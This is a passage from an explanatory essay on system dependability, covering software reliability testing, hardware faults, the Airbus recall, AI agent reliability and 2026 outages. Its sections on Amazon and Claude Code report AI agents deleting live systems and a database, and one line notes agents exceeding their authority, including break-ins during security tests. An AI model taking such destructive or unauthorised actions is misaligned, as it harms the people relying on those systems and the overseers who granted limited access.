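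Expert judgment has to fill some of the gap left by testing. In *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) expect it to remain important because much of the uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and they want to treat the expert's confidence mathematically. Suppose an engineer is 99.9 percent sure that a shutdown system fails less than once in a million emergencies. If she is wrong, the system might fail every time. On that worst-case assumption, the chance of failure in the next emergency is about one in 1,000, almost all of it from her doubt. To make a stronger claim, she needs better reasons to trust her estimate, because a lower estimate held with the same confidence would hardly change the result.

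By 2011, cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible. Littlewood and Strigini thought this moved the limit on what testing could show but did not remove it, because the simulation might be unrealistic and the program checking the results might be wrong. They said they had never set a fixed limit for all software, since a shutdown program of a few lines is very different from an air traffic control system. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) likewise found that measuring reliability was possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case.

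According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related control systems, strongly recommends statistical testing at its strictest level while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability. In practice, companies mostly follow recommended development methods. That is sensible, but Littlewood and Strigini complained that experts still did not agree on what failure rate anyone could claim for software developed this way. They preferred to accept a less demanding target openly, at least early in a system's life, and let society decide whether the risk was worth taking.

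### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*N-version programming* uses separately written programs to guard against faults in any one of them. If three programs each fail on one input in a million, and they fail independently, a majority vote should go wrong on only about three inputs in a trillion. The technique has been in use for decades. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the flaps and slats on the wings, and the system disconnected if they disagreed. Two researchers tested whether separately written programs do fail independently.

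John Knight and Nancy Leveson had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile (*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, 1986). The students were not allowed to discuss their work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million more and compared the answers with those of a program they had good reason to trust.

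Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99 percent of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million cases, and eight failed together on two of those. If the programs had failed independently, each at its own observed rate, two or more would have failed together on only about 126 cases.

About half of the faults involved more than one program. Several students had assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in mathematics but not on a computer that rounds its numbers. Others forgot one of the possible arrangements when checking whether three points lay on a straight line. The most experienced real-time programmer in the group made some of the same mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini offer a second explanation, that some inputs are harder than others. If one program fails on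 an input, this suggests that the input is hard, so another program is more likely to fail on it too, even if the two programmers had nothing in common.

The result annoyed supporters of N-version programming. The main critics were Algirdas Avižienis, who later helped write the standard vocabulary of faults and failures, and several of his former students. They objected that the students in the experiment had worked casually, that 200 acceptance tests were too few and that the program was too small to allow much variety. In their own study, six versions written under stricter rules had only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

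In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that independence concerns whether programs fail on the same input, which can happen even if their faults look quite different. The critics had counted identical faults and had not tested for independence. Knight and Leveson also noted that their programs failed less often than those in the critics' earlier experiments, for which failure rates were available. Both sides had used small programs, so program size was a weak objection. The students at the two universities were 3,000 miles apart, and all the shared failures involved programs from both.

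The best answer to the critics came from a NASA group that included one of them. It repeated the experiment with 20 programs, developed by a method close to the one the critics recommended, and also rejected the hypothesis that programs fail independently. None of the experiments used professional teams on a full-sized system, so the size of the effect in industry is uncertain. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005), whose second author was another of the critics, still described the question as debatable.

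Separate versions can still improve reliability, despite both results. In the 1986 experiment, letting three programs vote reduced the average failure rate from 0.0007 to 0.00004, or about 18-fold. If the programs had failed independently, the reduction could have been several hundred-fold. A company that assumed independence would have gotten a real improvement, but a much smaller one than it expected.

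It might also have been unable to discover the mistake. Butler and Finelli give the example of programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours. If the failures were independent, two programs would fail together about once in ten billion hours. If they actually failed together once in ten million hours, engineers could test them for 100 years, probably see no joint failure, and wrongly conclude that the programs were independent.

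Cost used to limit this approach, but people have begun experimenting with it again because language models can now write programs cheaply, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). But even programmers on opposite sides of a continent made the same mistakes, and versions written by one model, or by models trained on much the same text, could easily share more of them.

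### AI as a finder of faults

AI models can also search existing code for faults. *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues* (Deutscher, 2026) reported in November that leading models had found thousands of software vulnerabilities (faults that an attacker could exploit) over the previous few months. If people had overlooked these faults for years, as they often do, then AI has made fault-finding considerably better, and a grid company should use it.

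The number is hard to interpret, however, because Deutscher doesn't say how many of the findings developers confirmed or how many were serious. For comparison, developers had fixed or confirmed 143 of the 500 findings from Yuan's much simpler tool. The others were not necessarily false alarms, but somebody had to examine them. Each real fault also needs a repair, which takes time to test and may itself cause an outage if companies rush it.

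Finding many faults doesn't show how many remain, either. One way to estimate that is to have two models search the same code separately. If they find mostly the same faults, there may be few left. But the models may also overlook the same faults, a problem Knight and Leveson found in programmers. Vulnerabilities are also only one kind of fault, and a model that is good at finding them may be less good at predicting that a server will stall under heavy traffic.

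Most of the methods in this section are harder to apply to an AI model. Butler and Finelli observe that software is correct or incorrect only in relation to its specification. Engineers can write a line or two to specify a program that sorts names alphabetically, but developers train a model on examples largely because they can't write down the right answer for every situation. Someone who wants to prove that a model always gives good advice to a grid operator must first define good advice. A reviewer also can't search the model's billions of numbers for comments such as "TODO" that mark unfinished work.

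Experts can still test a model by judging its answers to thousands of sample cases, and the 3/T rule applies if the cases resemble real use and the experts are right. Engineers can also specify and prove narrower things about the ordinary software around the model. For example, a separate program could block any command that would disconnect a hospital's last supply line, whatever the model recommended. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) advised developers to state exactly what they claim for a system, since no system is dependable in every respect. Engineers can check a specific claim such as "this program will never send that command," but they can't check "this model is safe to run the grid" until somebody explains what it means.

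Even a long record without failures may not apply after a developer retrains a model or replaces it with a newer one, because the behaviour can change in ways that nobody documented. The old test hours are evidence about the new model only to the extent that it resembles the old one, and engineers have no better measure of that resemblance than Littlewood and Strigini had for ordinary programs in 1993.

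## How hardware faults are found and contained

Even a correct program can give wrong answers if the computer running it is faulty. Parts wear out, radiation changes stored data, and some processors make calculation errors without any sign of a fault. Engineers have good defences against most of these faults, but many are designed to handle only one fault at a time.

### Parts that wear out

Disks, fans and memory chips wear out with age and use, and many show signs of trouble before they fail. For example, a disk may need several attempts to read a file. Computers also run *self-tests*, in which a part does a task with a known result, and staff replace any part that gives the wrong result. If the equipment must not stop, they can replace parts at a fixed age and keep a spare ready in case one fails sooner.

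A worn part can also change data while appearing to work normally. A *checksum*, a short number that a computer calculates from a file and stores with it, can reveal this. The computer repeats the calculation when it reads the file again, and a different result means that something has changed. The checksum can't restore the file, so recovery requires a second copy.

*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) cites a 2008 study by the storage company NetApp, which followed 1.53 million disk drives for 41 months and found over 400,000 checksum mismatches. The disk controllers had missed about 30,000 of them, which were found only when the system scanned its stored data for errors. Without such scans, corruption in a file that nobody opens is a latent fault, which people may discover only when they need the file.

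### Flipped bits

Computers store data as bits, each of which is 0 or 1. A high-energy particle passing through a chip can flip a bit, which engineers call a *single event upset*. This usually does the chip no lasting damage, and the error disappears when the computer next writes to that bit. The atmosphere stops many of these particles, so upsets are more frequent in aircraft than on the ground. During a solar storm in November 2025, upsets could have reached about 60 an hour per gigabyte of aircraft memory, according to *Single Event Upset*, an article from SIDC, a Belgian space-weather centre.

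*Error-correcting memory* repairs most flipped bits automatically by storing extra check bits with the data. A small version called a Hamming code has seven positions, which hold four data bits and three check bits. Each check requires an even number of 1s among the positions it covers:

- Check 1 covers positions 1, 3, 5 and 7.
- Check 2 covers positions 2, 3, 6 and 7.
- Check 4 covers positions 4, 5, 6 and 7.

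If the bit in position 6 flips, checks 2 and 4 fail. Their numbers add up to 6, which identifies the bad bit, and the memory flips it back. But if the bits in positions 3 and 5 both flip, checks 2 and 4 fail again, and the memory wrongly flips the bit in position 6, which was correct. An extra check bit covering the whole group lets the memory detect a double error, but not repair it.

Daniels (2026) points out in *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* that airliners typically have error-correcting memory, but that it doesn't protect the small stores of data inside the processor. Daniels helped write the landing-gear software for the Airbus A380, and the European regulator required that software to guard against upsets too. His team kept three copies of all critical data, one with every 0 and 1 reversed. If an upset corrupted one copy, the program could restore it from another.

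### Majority voting

Engineers can also use three copies of a whole computer. In *majority voting*, all three do the same calculation, and a voter passes on the answer that at least two of them give. With only two computers, a mismatch shows that something is wrong but not which computer is at fault.

If each unit works with probability R, all three work with probability R³. Exactly two work with probability 3R²(1 − R), because any one of the three could be the unit that fails. The sum, 3R² − 2R³, is the probability that the vote is correct. At R = 0.99, a single unit fails 1 time in 100, while the group fails about 3 times in 10,000.

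Majority voting makes a system less reliable than a single unit when each unit is more likely to fail than to work, so worn units still need to be replaced. If three worn units each have a 40 percent chance of working, the chance that at least two of them work is only about 35 percent.

The formula also assumes that the units fail independently. Suppose a tenth of each unit's failures come from something that disables all three, such as the loss of a shared power supply. This happens 10 times in 10,000, and voting can't help. Independent failures make the vote fail about 2 more times, for a total of about 12. The shared cause accounts for about four-fifths of the group's failures.

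| Share of each unit's failures that hit all three | Group failures in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| 1% | 4 |
| 10% | 12 |
| 50% | 51 |

The voter is a shared part too. If it fails once in 1,000, it adds about 10 failures per 10,000 attempts, so designers try to keep it very simple.

To reduce shared failures, airliners often use flight computers with different hardware and software from different manufacturers, according to Astronomy's *Did solar radiation ground 6,000 planes?* (2025). This helps, but separately written programs still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

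### Processors that compute wrongly

In *silent data corruption*, hardware produces wrong results without reporting an error. Error-correcting memory does not catch a processor's arithmetic mistake, because the computer calculates the check bits from the wrong answer.

*Silent Data Corruptions at Scale* (Dixit, Pendharkar and colleagues, 2021) describes a processor in the data centres of Facebook, now Meta, that calculated 1.1 to the power of 53 as 0, when the answer, rounded down, is 156. A program was using the result as a file size, so it treated files that contained data as empty and left them out. The paper reports that the processor's own error reporting misses such errors, and that engineers can need months to trace them. Facebook ran a large collection of tests on hundreds of thousands of machines. Its engineers concluded that they needed software that tolerates wrong results, as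 well as better hardware and testing.

Google reported the same problem that year in *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021). Some processor cores, the parts that carry out instructions, had passed the manufacturer's tests but occasionally computed wrongly. The paper calls these cores "mercurial" and reports a few per several thousand machines. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* gives Meta's figure as about one machine in 1,000. At that rate, a company with 100,000 machines would have about 100 faulty ones.

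Repeating a calculation on the same processor catches a temporary fault, but a defective circuit may give the same wrong answer twice. Repeating it on a second processor is a better check, though it doubles the computation. Self-tests require less computation, but they can miss a defect that affects only certain numbers.

### Corrupted calculations in AI models

Companies train large AI models on thousands of processors that work together for weeks, so even rare hardware faults become routine. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 language model on 16,384 graphics processors. That is about one every three hours, even though the rate per processor was only about one in six years. Nearly half of the interruptions came from the processors, their memory or the links between them.

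Unlike those failures, silent corruption does not stop the training. The same paper puts it at one event every one to two weeks in large training runs, or roughly four to eight in a run as long as Llama 3's. This estimate is second-hand, and any count of silent errors omits those that nobody detected.

The harm depends on which bit flips. One common format stores each number in 16 bits: one for the sign, eight for the exponent, which sets the rough size, and seven for the finer detail. If the last bit of 0.5 flips, the number becomes about 0.504, which rarely matters. If the top bit of the exponent flips, 0.5 becomes a number with 39 digits.

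Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, observed this range of effects in language models with 60 million to 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Some corruption resembled harmless rounding noise. Other faults caused invalid values that spread through the model, brief jumps in its error score, or lasting changes to its parameters. The researchers flagged suspicious updates and repeated the latest training step, which worked well in their experiments. This might work less well if a processor is permanently defective, unless a different processor repeats the step.

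*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that on affected machines a model's parameters could drift away from the correct values while its *loss*, the usual measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed much the same. A company that watched only the loss could see a sudden jump but would miss this drift. The drifted model differs from the one the company meant to train, but it is not necessarily worse, since different sets of parameters can predict text about equally well.

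In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) deliberately introduced errors while training two models to find out where errors do the most damage. While a model was making predictions, the persistent harm came from errors in the calculations that decide which words should influence each other. While it was working out how to adjust its parameters, the size of the numbers mattered more than where the error occurred. Protecting the vulnerable calculations added 1.65 to 6.76 percent to the running time, far less than running every calculation twice would. Both models had at most about a billion parameters, so the added time could be different for the largest models.

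These studies concern training, so they do not show how often a flipped bit changes a finished model's answers. In principle, an error in one calculation affects one answer, while a flipped bit in a stored parameter can affect every answer until somebody reloads the model. Checksums would detect the changed parameter, because parameters normally stay fixed after training. A passing calculation error would be much harder to trace. Language models also make mistakes on healthy hardware, so a user who got a wrong answer would have no reason to suspect the processor.

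A grid company could run its model on three machines and use the majority answer. If the copies normally give identical answers, this would remove most hardware errors but not the model's own mistakes.

### The Airbus recall of 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was flying from Cancún to Newark at 35,000 feet, in smooth air, when its nose suddenly dropped. The plane lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries. The crew diverted to Tampa. These details come from a preliminary report by the NTSB, the American accident investigator, reproduced on the independent website NTSB Reports (2025).

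According to AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025*, JetBlue traced the drop to one of the aircraft's two *elevator aileron computers* (ELACs), which control pitch and roll, and replaced that computer. The A320 has three other flight-control computers, and Astronomy describes all five as constantly checking each other. The French investigator's notice, BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, reports that the drop lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it, and that it probably happened during a switch between ELACs. If so, the aircraft's redundancy may have limited the drop, but it did not prevent the injuries.

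On 28 November, Airbus warned airlines that one type of ELAC running software version L104 was vulnerable to solar flares. In the worst case, the elevators (the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose) could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure. European and American regulators ordered airlines to deal with the problem before the next flight. The recall covered about 6,000 aircraft, roughly half of the A320 family in service.

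Most of the affected aircraft needed only the previous software version, L103+. AeroMorning reported that Airbus had developed L104 to reduce the risk of losing control in flight. It also reported Airbus's estimate of about three hours of work per aircraft. The FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) put the labour at $255 for each affected American aircraft. By 1 December, fewer than 100 aircraft worldwide still needed the work.

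According to SIDC, Airbus had tested several explanations on a simulator connected to real aircraft parts and ruled out all but one, a bit flipped by radiation. But there was no solar storm on 30 October. Keith Ryden and Clive Dyer, radiation specialists quoted in the University of Surrey's *Expert comment* (2025), found it "somewhat puzzling" that Airbus had referred to intense solar radiation, because the aircraft would have been exposed only to normal levels for its altitude. Many specialists think a cosmic ray from outside the solar system is more likely, since these arrive all the time.

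The official documents claim less about the cause. The NTSB's preliminary report lists the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor and does not mention radiation. The FAA's order refers only to a malfunction of the computer. The NTSB was still investigating in May 2026, according to Daniels.

If radiation did flip a bit, the software's role still needs explaining, because a new program can't make particles hit a chip more often. Matthew Owens, a space physicist quoted by Astronomy, assumes that the older version keeps the resulting glitch from becoming serious. Daniels guesses that L104 added a function that the other computers did not cross-check, and that its critical data lacked protection such as triple copies. According to *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, a discussion among safety engineers, Thales, which made the computer, told Reuters that it was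 not responsible for the software behind the function in question.

The storm of 11 November was an accidental test of the radiation theory. It briefly raised radiation at cruising altitude to almost ten times its normal level, more than two weeks before the recall, when airlines were still using L104. SIDC's detailed account of the storm mentions no second incident. This is only weak evidence against the theory, because the peak was short and the fault may occur only if a particular bit flips at a particular moment.

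An earlier case shows how one faulty unit can cause an accident despite redundancy. In 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 pitched down violently over the Indian Ocean, injuring more than 100 people. One of its three units for measuring air data and motion had sent false spikes in its readings of the angle between the wings and the airflow. Two spikes about 1.2 seconds apart led the flight-control computers to respond as if the aircraft were about to stall, and they pushed the nose down. The other two units were meant to outvote a faulty one, but a design limitation in the software let this rare pattern through. SIDC reports that investigators thought radiation was extremely unlikely to have caused the spikes, while Astronomy reports that they considered it possible. Airbus redesigned how the computers handled the data, which made the aircraft safer whether or not radiation was the cause.

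Airbus and the regulators also acted on the A320 before anyone had established the cause. They could move quickly because airlines could reinstall an earlier software version in hours. Microsoft had no similarly quick way to revert when its months-old fix failed.

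## How AI systems fail at consequential tasks

Published scores for AI models are mostly averages, such as the share of test tasks a model completes. A grid company would need to know more than that, because it would rely on the model for similar tasks every day, and one failure could black out a city. If a model succeeds in 90 percent of attempts, and the attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9 to the power of 8, or about 43 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of eight successes in a row, it would need to succeed in almost 99 percent of attempts.

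### Reliability and average ability

Suppose one model always completes nine kinds of task and always fails at a tenth, while another fails at random one time in ten on every kind. Both have an average success rate of 90 percent across the ten kinds. A company could find out which kind of task the first model fails at and give it to a person, but it couldn't do this with the second model, which might fail at any task.

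Real models are somewhere in between. In *τ-bench* (2024), Yao, Shinn and colleagues tested AI agents, which are models that complete tasks by taking a series of actions in other software. They gave the agents simulated customer-service requests, such as changing an order, and repeated each request several times. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, handled about 60 percent of the retail requests correctly on a single attempt, but fewer than 25 percent correctly on all eight attempts. If its failures had been purely random, it would have handled fewer than 2 percent correctly all eight times. So it was dependable on some requests, but failed at others that it had handled correctly on another attempt.

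Newer agents are far more capable, but *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that their reliability had improved only slightly. Besides accuracy, the paper measured whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, whether it copes with small changes in wording or surroundings, whether its stated confidence predicts its success, and how much harm its failures do. It tested 14 models on two sets of tasks, neither of which resembles control-room work, and companies have released stronger models since. The measures would still be useful to a utility, which can tolerate frequent small errors more easily than a rare disastrous one.

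Reliability also depends on how long a task is. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced a measure of this in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's *time horizon* is the length of task it completes at a given success rate, where length means how long a human expert takes. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs each model about eight times on each task and fits a curve showing how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR published these estimates for three leading models of 2025, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI:

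| Model | Task length at 50% success | Task length at 80% success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February) | 59 minutes | 15 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August) | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November) | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |

Between February and November, the 50 percent figure rose almost fivefold, while the 80 percent figure did not quite double. Part of the difference may be noise, since METR's margin of error for Opus 4.5 at 50 percent success ran from under two hours to more than 20 hours.

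Few people would accept 80 percent success for switching at a substation. Extending GPT-5's curve to 99 percent success reduces the task length to about half a minute. This estimate is rough, because it extends the curve a long way and a few faulty test tasks could spoil any measurement of 99 percent success. But it gives some idea of how much more reliability a consequential task needs than a headline figure reflects.

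In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the time horizons of 14 models with a new set of tasks. The results mostly fell within the old margins of error, though GPT-5's 50 percent horizon rose to more than three and a half hours. The best models then became too capable for the new tasks to measure reliably too, and the May 2026 edition of METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that its results above 16 hours are unreliable.

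The tasks also come from software and research. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found that time horizons were dozens of times shorter for operating ordinary computer programs through the screen than for those tasks. A time horizon measured on programming is therefore a poor guide to how well an AI system would operate a power grid.

In November 2026, METR published harder tests, including open-ended ones, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models continued to improve quickly at tasks a computer can check but were weaker at tasks requiring judgment. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026). These were AI research tasks, but many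 of a grid operator's decisions are also hard to check. An operator who cuts power to a district to prevent a blackout may never learn whether the blackout would have happened.

The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that even the 80 percent figures exaggerate what models can do in real work. He compared them with data on how OpenAI uses AI internally. From June to October 2026, the length of real research tasks that models could complete with 80 percent success grew much more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart predicted. The data cover only four months at one company, but the gap is plausible because real work is messier than tests that a computer can mark.

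### When errors strike together

Suppose 100 control rooms each have an operator who makes the wrong decision in 1 percent of cases, independently of the others. If all of them face a decision at the same moment, on average one will get it wrong, and the chance that ten or more do is about one in 13 million. Suppose copies of one AI model then replace all 100 operators. Each copy is wrong in 0.5 percent of cases, but they are all wrong in the same cases. The average number of mistakes falls by half, but in one of every 200 cases all 100 control rooms make the wrong decision.

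Over 200 decisions, the operators would make about 200 mistakes and the model about 100. If every mistake does the same harm, the model is better. But on a power grid, harm probably grows faster than the number of mistakes, because neighbouring areas can't help each other when they are all in trouble. Suppose harm grows with the square of the number of control rooms that fail together, so that two failures do four times as much harm as one. Then the operators cause an average of about 2 units of harm per decision, and the model 50. Nobody has shown that harm follows a square, but any rule that makes joint failures much worse than separate ones counts against the model.

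The example simplifies both the AI case and the human case. A hundred control rooms never face identical situations, and copies of a model may respond differently to different data. Human operators are not fully independent, especially if they all follow the same bad procedure. In the Spanish blackout of 2025, many power plants had unsuitable protection settings that were not caused by AI.

Utilities that buy AI models from different companies to avoid joint errors may still make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Each question had four options, so models that picked wrong answers at random would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company, or with the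 same design, had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models shared many errors even when different companies had built them.

In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) similarly found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved. Their measure allowed for the fact that two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right.

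These results may somewhat overstate the problem. Some questions in published tests have wrong official answers, and when two models both answer such a question correctly, they are counted as sharing a mistake. Such cases may make up a larger share of the recorded mistakes of better models.

Even moderate overlap between two models' errors makes the second model much less useful as a check. If each model is wrong in 1 percent of cases and their errors are independent, both are wrong in one case in 10,000. If a third of one model's errors fall in the same cases as the other's, both are wrong in one case in 300. The 60 percent figure from Kim and colleagues doesn't measure this overlap, because it covers only cases in which both models were wrong.

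As Masley's example suggests, one correction could reach the model in all 100 control rooms, whereas retraining one careless operator would not improve the other 99. Over many years, this could make the model much safer than the operators, if the early joint failures do limited harm. But a language model may be harder to correct than ordinary software, because retraining it to remove one mistake may change its other answers too.

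### Amazon's disputed outages

Test results can't show how AI agents behave inside a working business. The best-known cases come from Amazon, where engineers have used the company's own AI tools on live systems. Amazon and the press disagree about what went wrong.

An AI coding agent interrupted a service at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, for 13 hours in mid-December 2025, according to four people familiar with the matter who spoke to the Financial Times. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises their account. Engineers had let the agent, Kiro, make certain changes, and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. The engineers had given the AI tools the same permissions they had, and the changes did not need a second person's approval, which Amazon normally required. Amazon employees also described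 an earlier outage involving another Amazon AI tool, Q Developer. A senior employee called the two outages "small but entirely foreseeable".

Amazon rejected this account. It attributed the December outage to "user error", saying that misconfigured access controls gave the engineer broader permissions than expected. The outage affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of two regions in mainland China. Amazon said the earlier incident did not affect any service that AWS customers use. By default, Kiro asks for authorisation before it acts. Amazon called the involvement of AI a coincidence because "the same issue could occur with any developer tool or manual action". It also said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

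Amazon and the newspaper's sources agree that Amazon's AI tools were involved and that the permissions were too broad. The accounts of the deletion and the outage's 13-hour length come from unnamed people, but Amazon's published statements dispute the cause and importance of the outage, not the order of events. In Reason's terms, the broad permissions were a latent condition, whether an engineer or an AI agent deleted the environment.

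Amazon is right that an engineer with those permissions could have done the same damage by hand, but that doesn't show how likely an engineer would be to choose that solution, and Amazon gave no figures on this. After the December outage, it required a second engineer to review changes to live systems. The Decoder thinks this is hard to square with Amazon's explanation, but a second review is also a sensible response to user error. Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* that Amazon wanted 80 percent of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week. Incidents involving AI would therefore have become more frequent even if the tools were no worse than people.

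A similar dispute followed several outages of Amazon's shopping website and app in early 2026. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that CNBC and the Financial Times saw internal documents that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". CNBC reported that somebody removed the reference to AI before a meeting about the outages. Amazon said that the meeting was a regular weekly one, that only one of the incidents involved AI, and that the cause was a user error which its systems had allowed to spread too far. The documents are better evidence than an unnamed person's memory, because two news organisations saw them. But the reference was in an early draft, and Amazon could have removed it because it was embarrassing or because it was wrong.

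Nolan also describes a case that nobody disputes, in which an engineer, Alexey Grigorev, was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Grigorev had made a small mistake in setting up his new laptop, which caused harm only when the agent acted on it, treating the live website as safe to delete and erasing a database that held years of course data. He recovered the data with help from AWS, and said he had relied on the agent too much and removed checks that should have stopped the deletion.

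Studies of AI-written code suggest that some faults arise earlier, while the AI is writing a program. CodeRabbit examined 470 proposed changes to open-source projects and found about 1.7 times as many problems in changes written by AI as in those written by people. CodeRabbit sells code-review software, so it profits from concern about such problems, and it did not measure how many of them caused failures in service. METR found that human reviewers would have rejected half of the AI solutions that had passed a leading programming test. Both results are from models available by early 2026, and newer models may write better code.

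AI developers also disclosed several cases in 2026 in which agents exceeded their authority, including break-ins at other organisations during security tests.

### Patches for flaws that AI found

In November 2026, AI contributed to outages less directly. AI models had found security flaws in widely used software, and organisations were rushing to install updates, called *patches*, to fix them. Officials linked this rush to failures at several banks and at the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals-intelligence agency.

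The number of patches had risen quickly. Microsoft's monthly update in October fixed about 1,400 security flaws, up from about 170 a year earlier, according to Wall Street Journal figures in Stanciuc (2026), *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*. Bank of America said in October that it had hired 1,000 contractors to work alongside 3,000 of its own staff on repairing flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model, according to Forlini (2026), *'A failure of implementation'*.

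The NSA case has the strongest evidence. On 21 October the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, told organisations to patch two flaws that AI had helped find in PHP, a programming language that about 70 percent of websites use. The NSA's internal network for classified information went down on 17 November. That day Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, said on television that patching after the PHP discovery had caused some systems "to not come back up when you patch them as expected", and that this had happened at the NSA. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* also cited several unnamed sources for the link.

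The NSA was more guarded. It described a "temporary degradation during scheduled routine maintenance", did not mention PHP or AI, and said its most important capabilities remained operational. Routine maintenance can include installing patches, so the two statements may be compatible. Two sources told CBS News the next day that the network was running again, but the agency kept staggering staff arrivals for fear that the network could not handle everyone logging on at once. On 20 November, people familiar with the network said it appeared to be fixed, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say*.

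On 16 November JPMorgan Chase, the largest American bank, had trouble processing transactions for several hours. The bank blamed "a software bug in on-premise hardware systems", according to The Business Times' *JPMorgan Chase bank reports 'software bug' is disrupting transactions*. An FBI official told Fox Business that software the bank had released that morning caused the trouble, according to Outlook India's *JPMorgan Chase Outage*. In these statements, neither the bank nor the official said whether the release contained security patches or involved AI. Customers of other banks also had delays, but JPMorgan said this was only because they were dealing with Chase.

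Three unnamed people told The Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA, in private conversations with members of Congress, had blamed the NSA and bank outages on rushed patches for flaws found by AI. Stanciuc repeated the report but noted that her publication had not verified it. Forlini reports that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, also linked the outages to botched patches. Warner called his assessment preliminary, and IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* notes that his statement gave no technical findings.

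The clearest public statement from a bank came on 24 November, when Bank of America's chief executive, Brian Moynihan, said that real-time patching in response to AI was causing the recent problems at banks (Betz, 2026, *Bank of America CEO explains what is behind recent banking tech outages*). Moynihan knows his own bank's systems, but he has less direct knowledge of what went wrong at JPMorgan. His explanation is also fairly convenient for a bank, because it presents an outage as a consequence of protecting customers.

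Officials disagreed about whether the outages were connected. *Consensus mounts that tech outages were fueled by patching of AI-discovered vulnerabilities* (Starks, 2026) reports that Clayton told a House committee they were unrelated, and that Representative James Walkinshaw replied that they were "not coincidences" because everyone was "frantically patching systems". Both could be right, because a shared rush to install patches makes separate faults in separate systems more likely.

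The outages may also have come close together by chance. *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* (Mathis, 2026) quotes John Herrman of New York magazine, who called them a "lumpy coincidence". Two of the largest failures that week, at Microsoft 365 and the FAA, were not attributed to AI. In WSB Radio's *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities*, Sarah Kreps of Cornell University was "fairly confident" that the rush to patch was the main cause of the series of outages, but conceded that "there is no smoking-gun explanation". Comparing failure rates before and after patches would provide better evidence than the timing of a few famous outages.

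If the officials are right, the AI models performed well by finding real faults, and the failures happened because people and procedures could not test and install so many repairs quickly. Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of the security company A Security, told Reuters that emergency patches often reach core systems within hours without full testing (Vicens and Anand, 2026, *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages*). A big improvement in one part of an organisation can overload another, so people who judge a machine together with its surroundings would expect such failures.

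Patching more slowly is also risky. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance compared patching with closing a cracked bridge for repairs, which is disruptive but better than letting it collapse. He expects the number of flaws to peak and then fall as companies repair old software. Attackers were known to have used only 1,363 of about 100,000 software flaws made public in 2026, according to Vicens and Anand, which suggests that organisations could sometimes wait. But defenders don't know in advance which flaws attackers will choose, and quick patching may be part of the reason so few are known to have been used.

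### AI in grid control rooms

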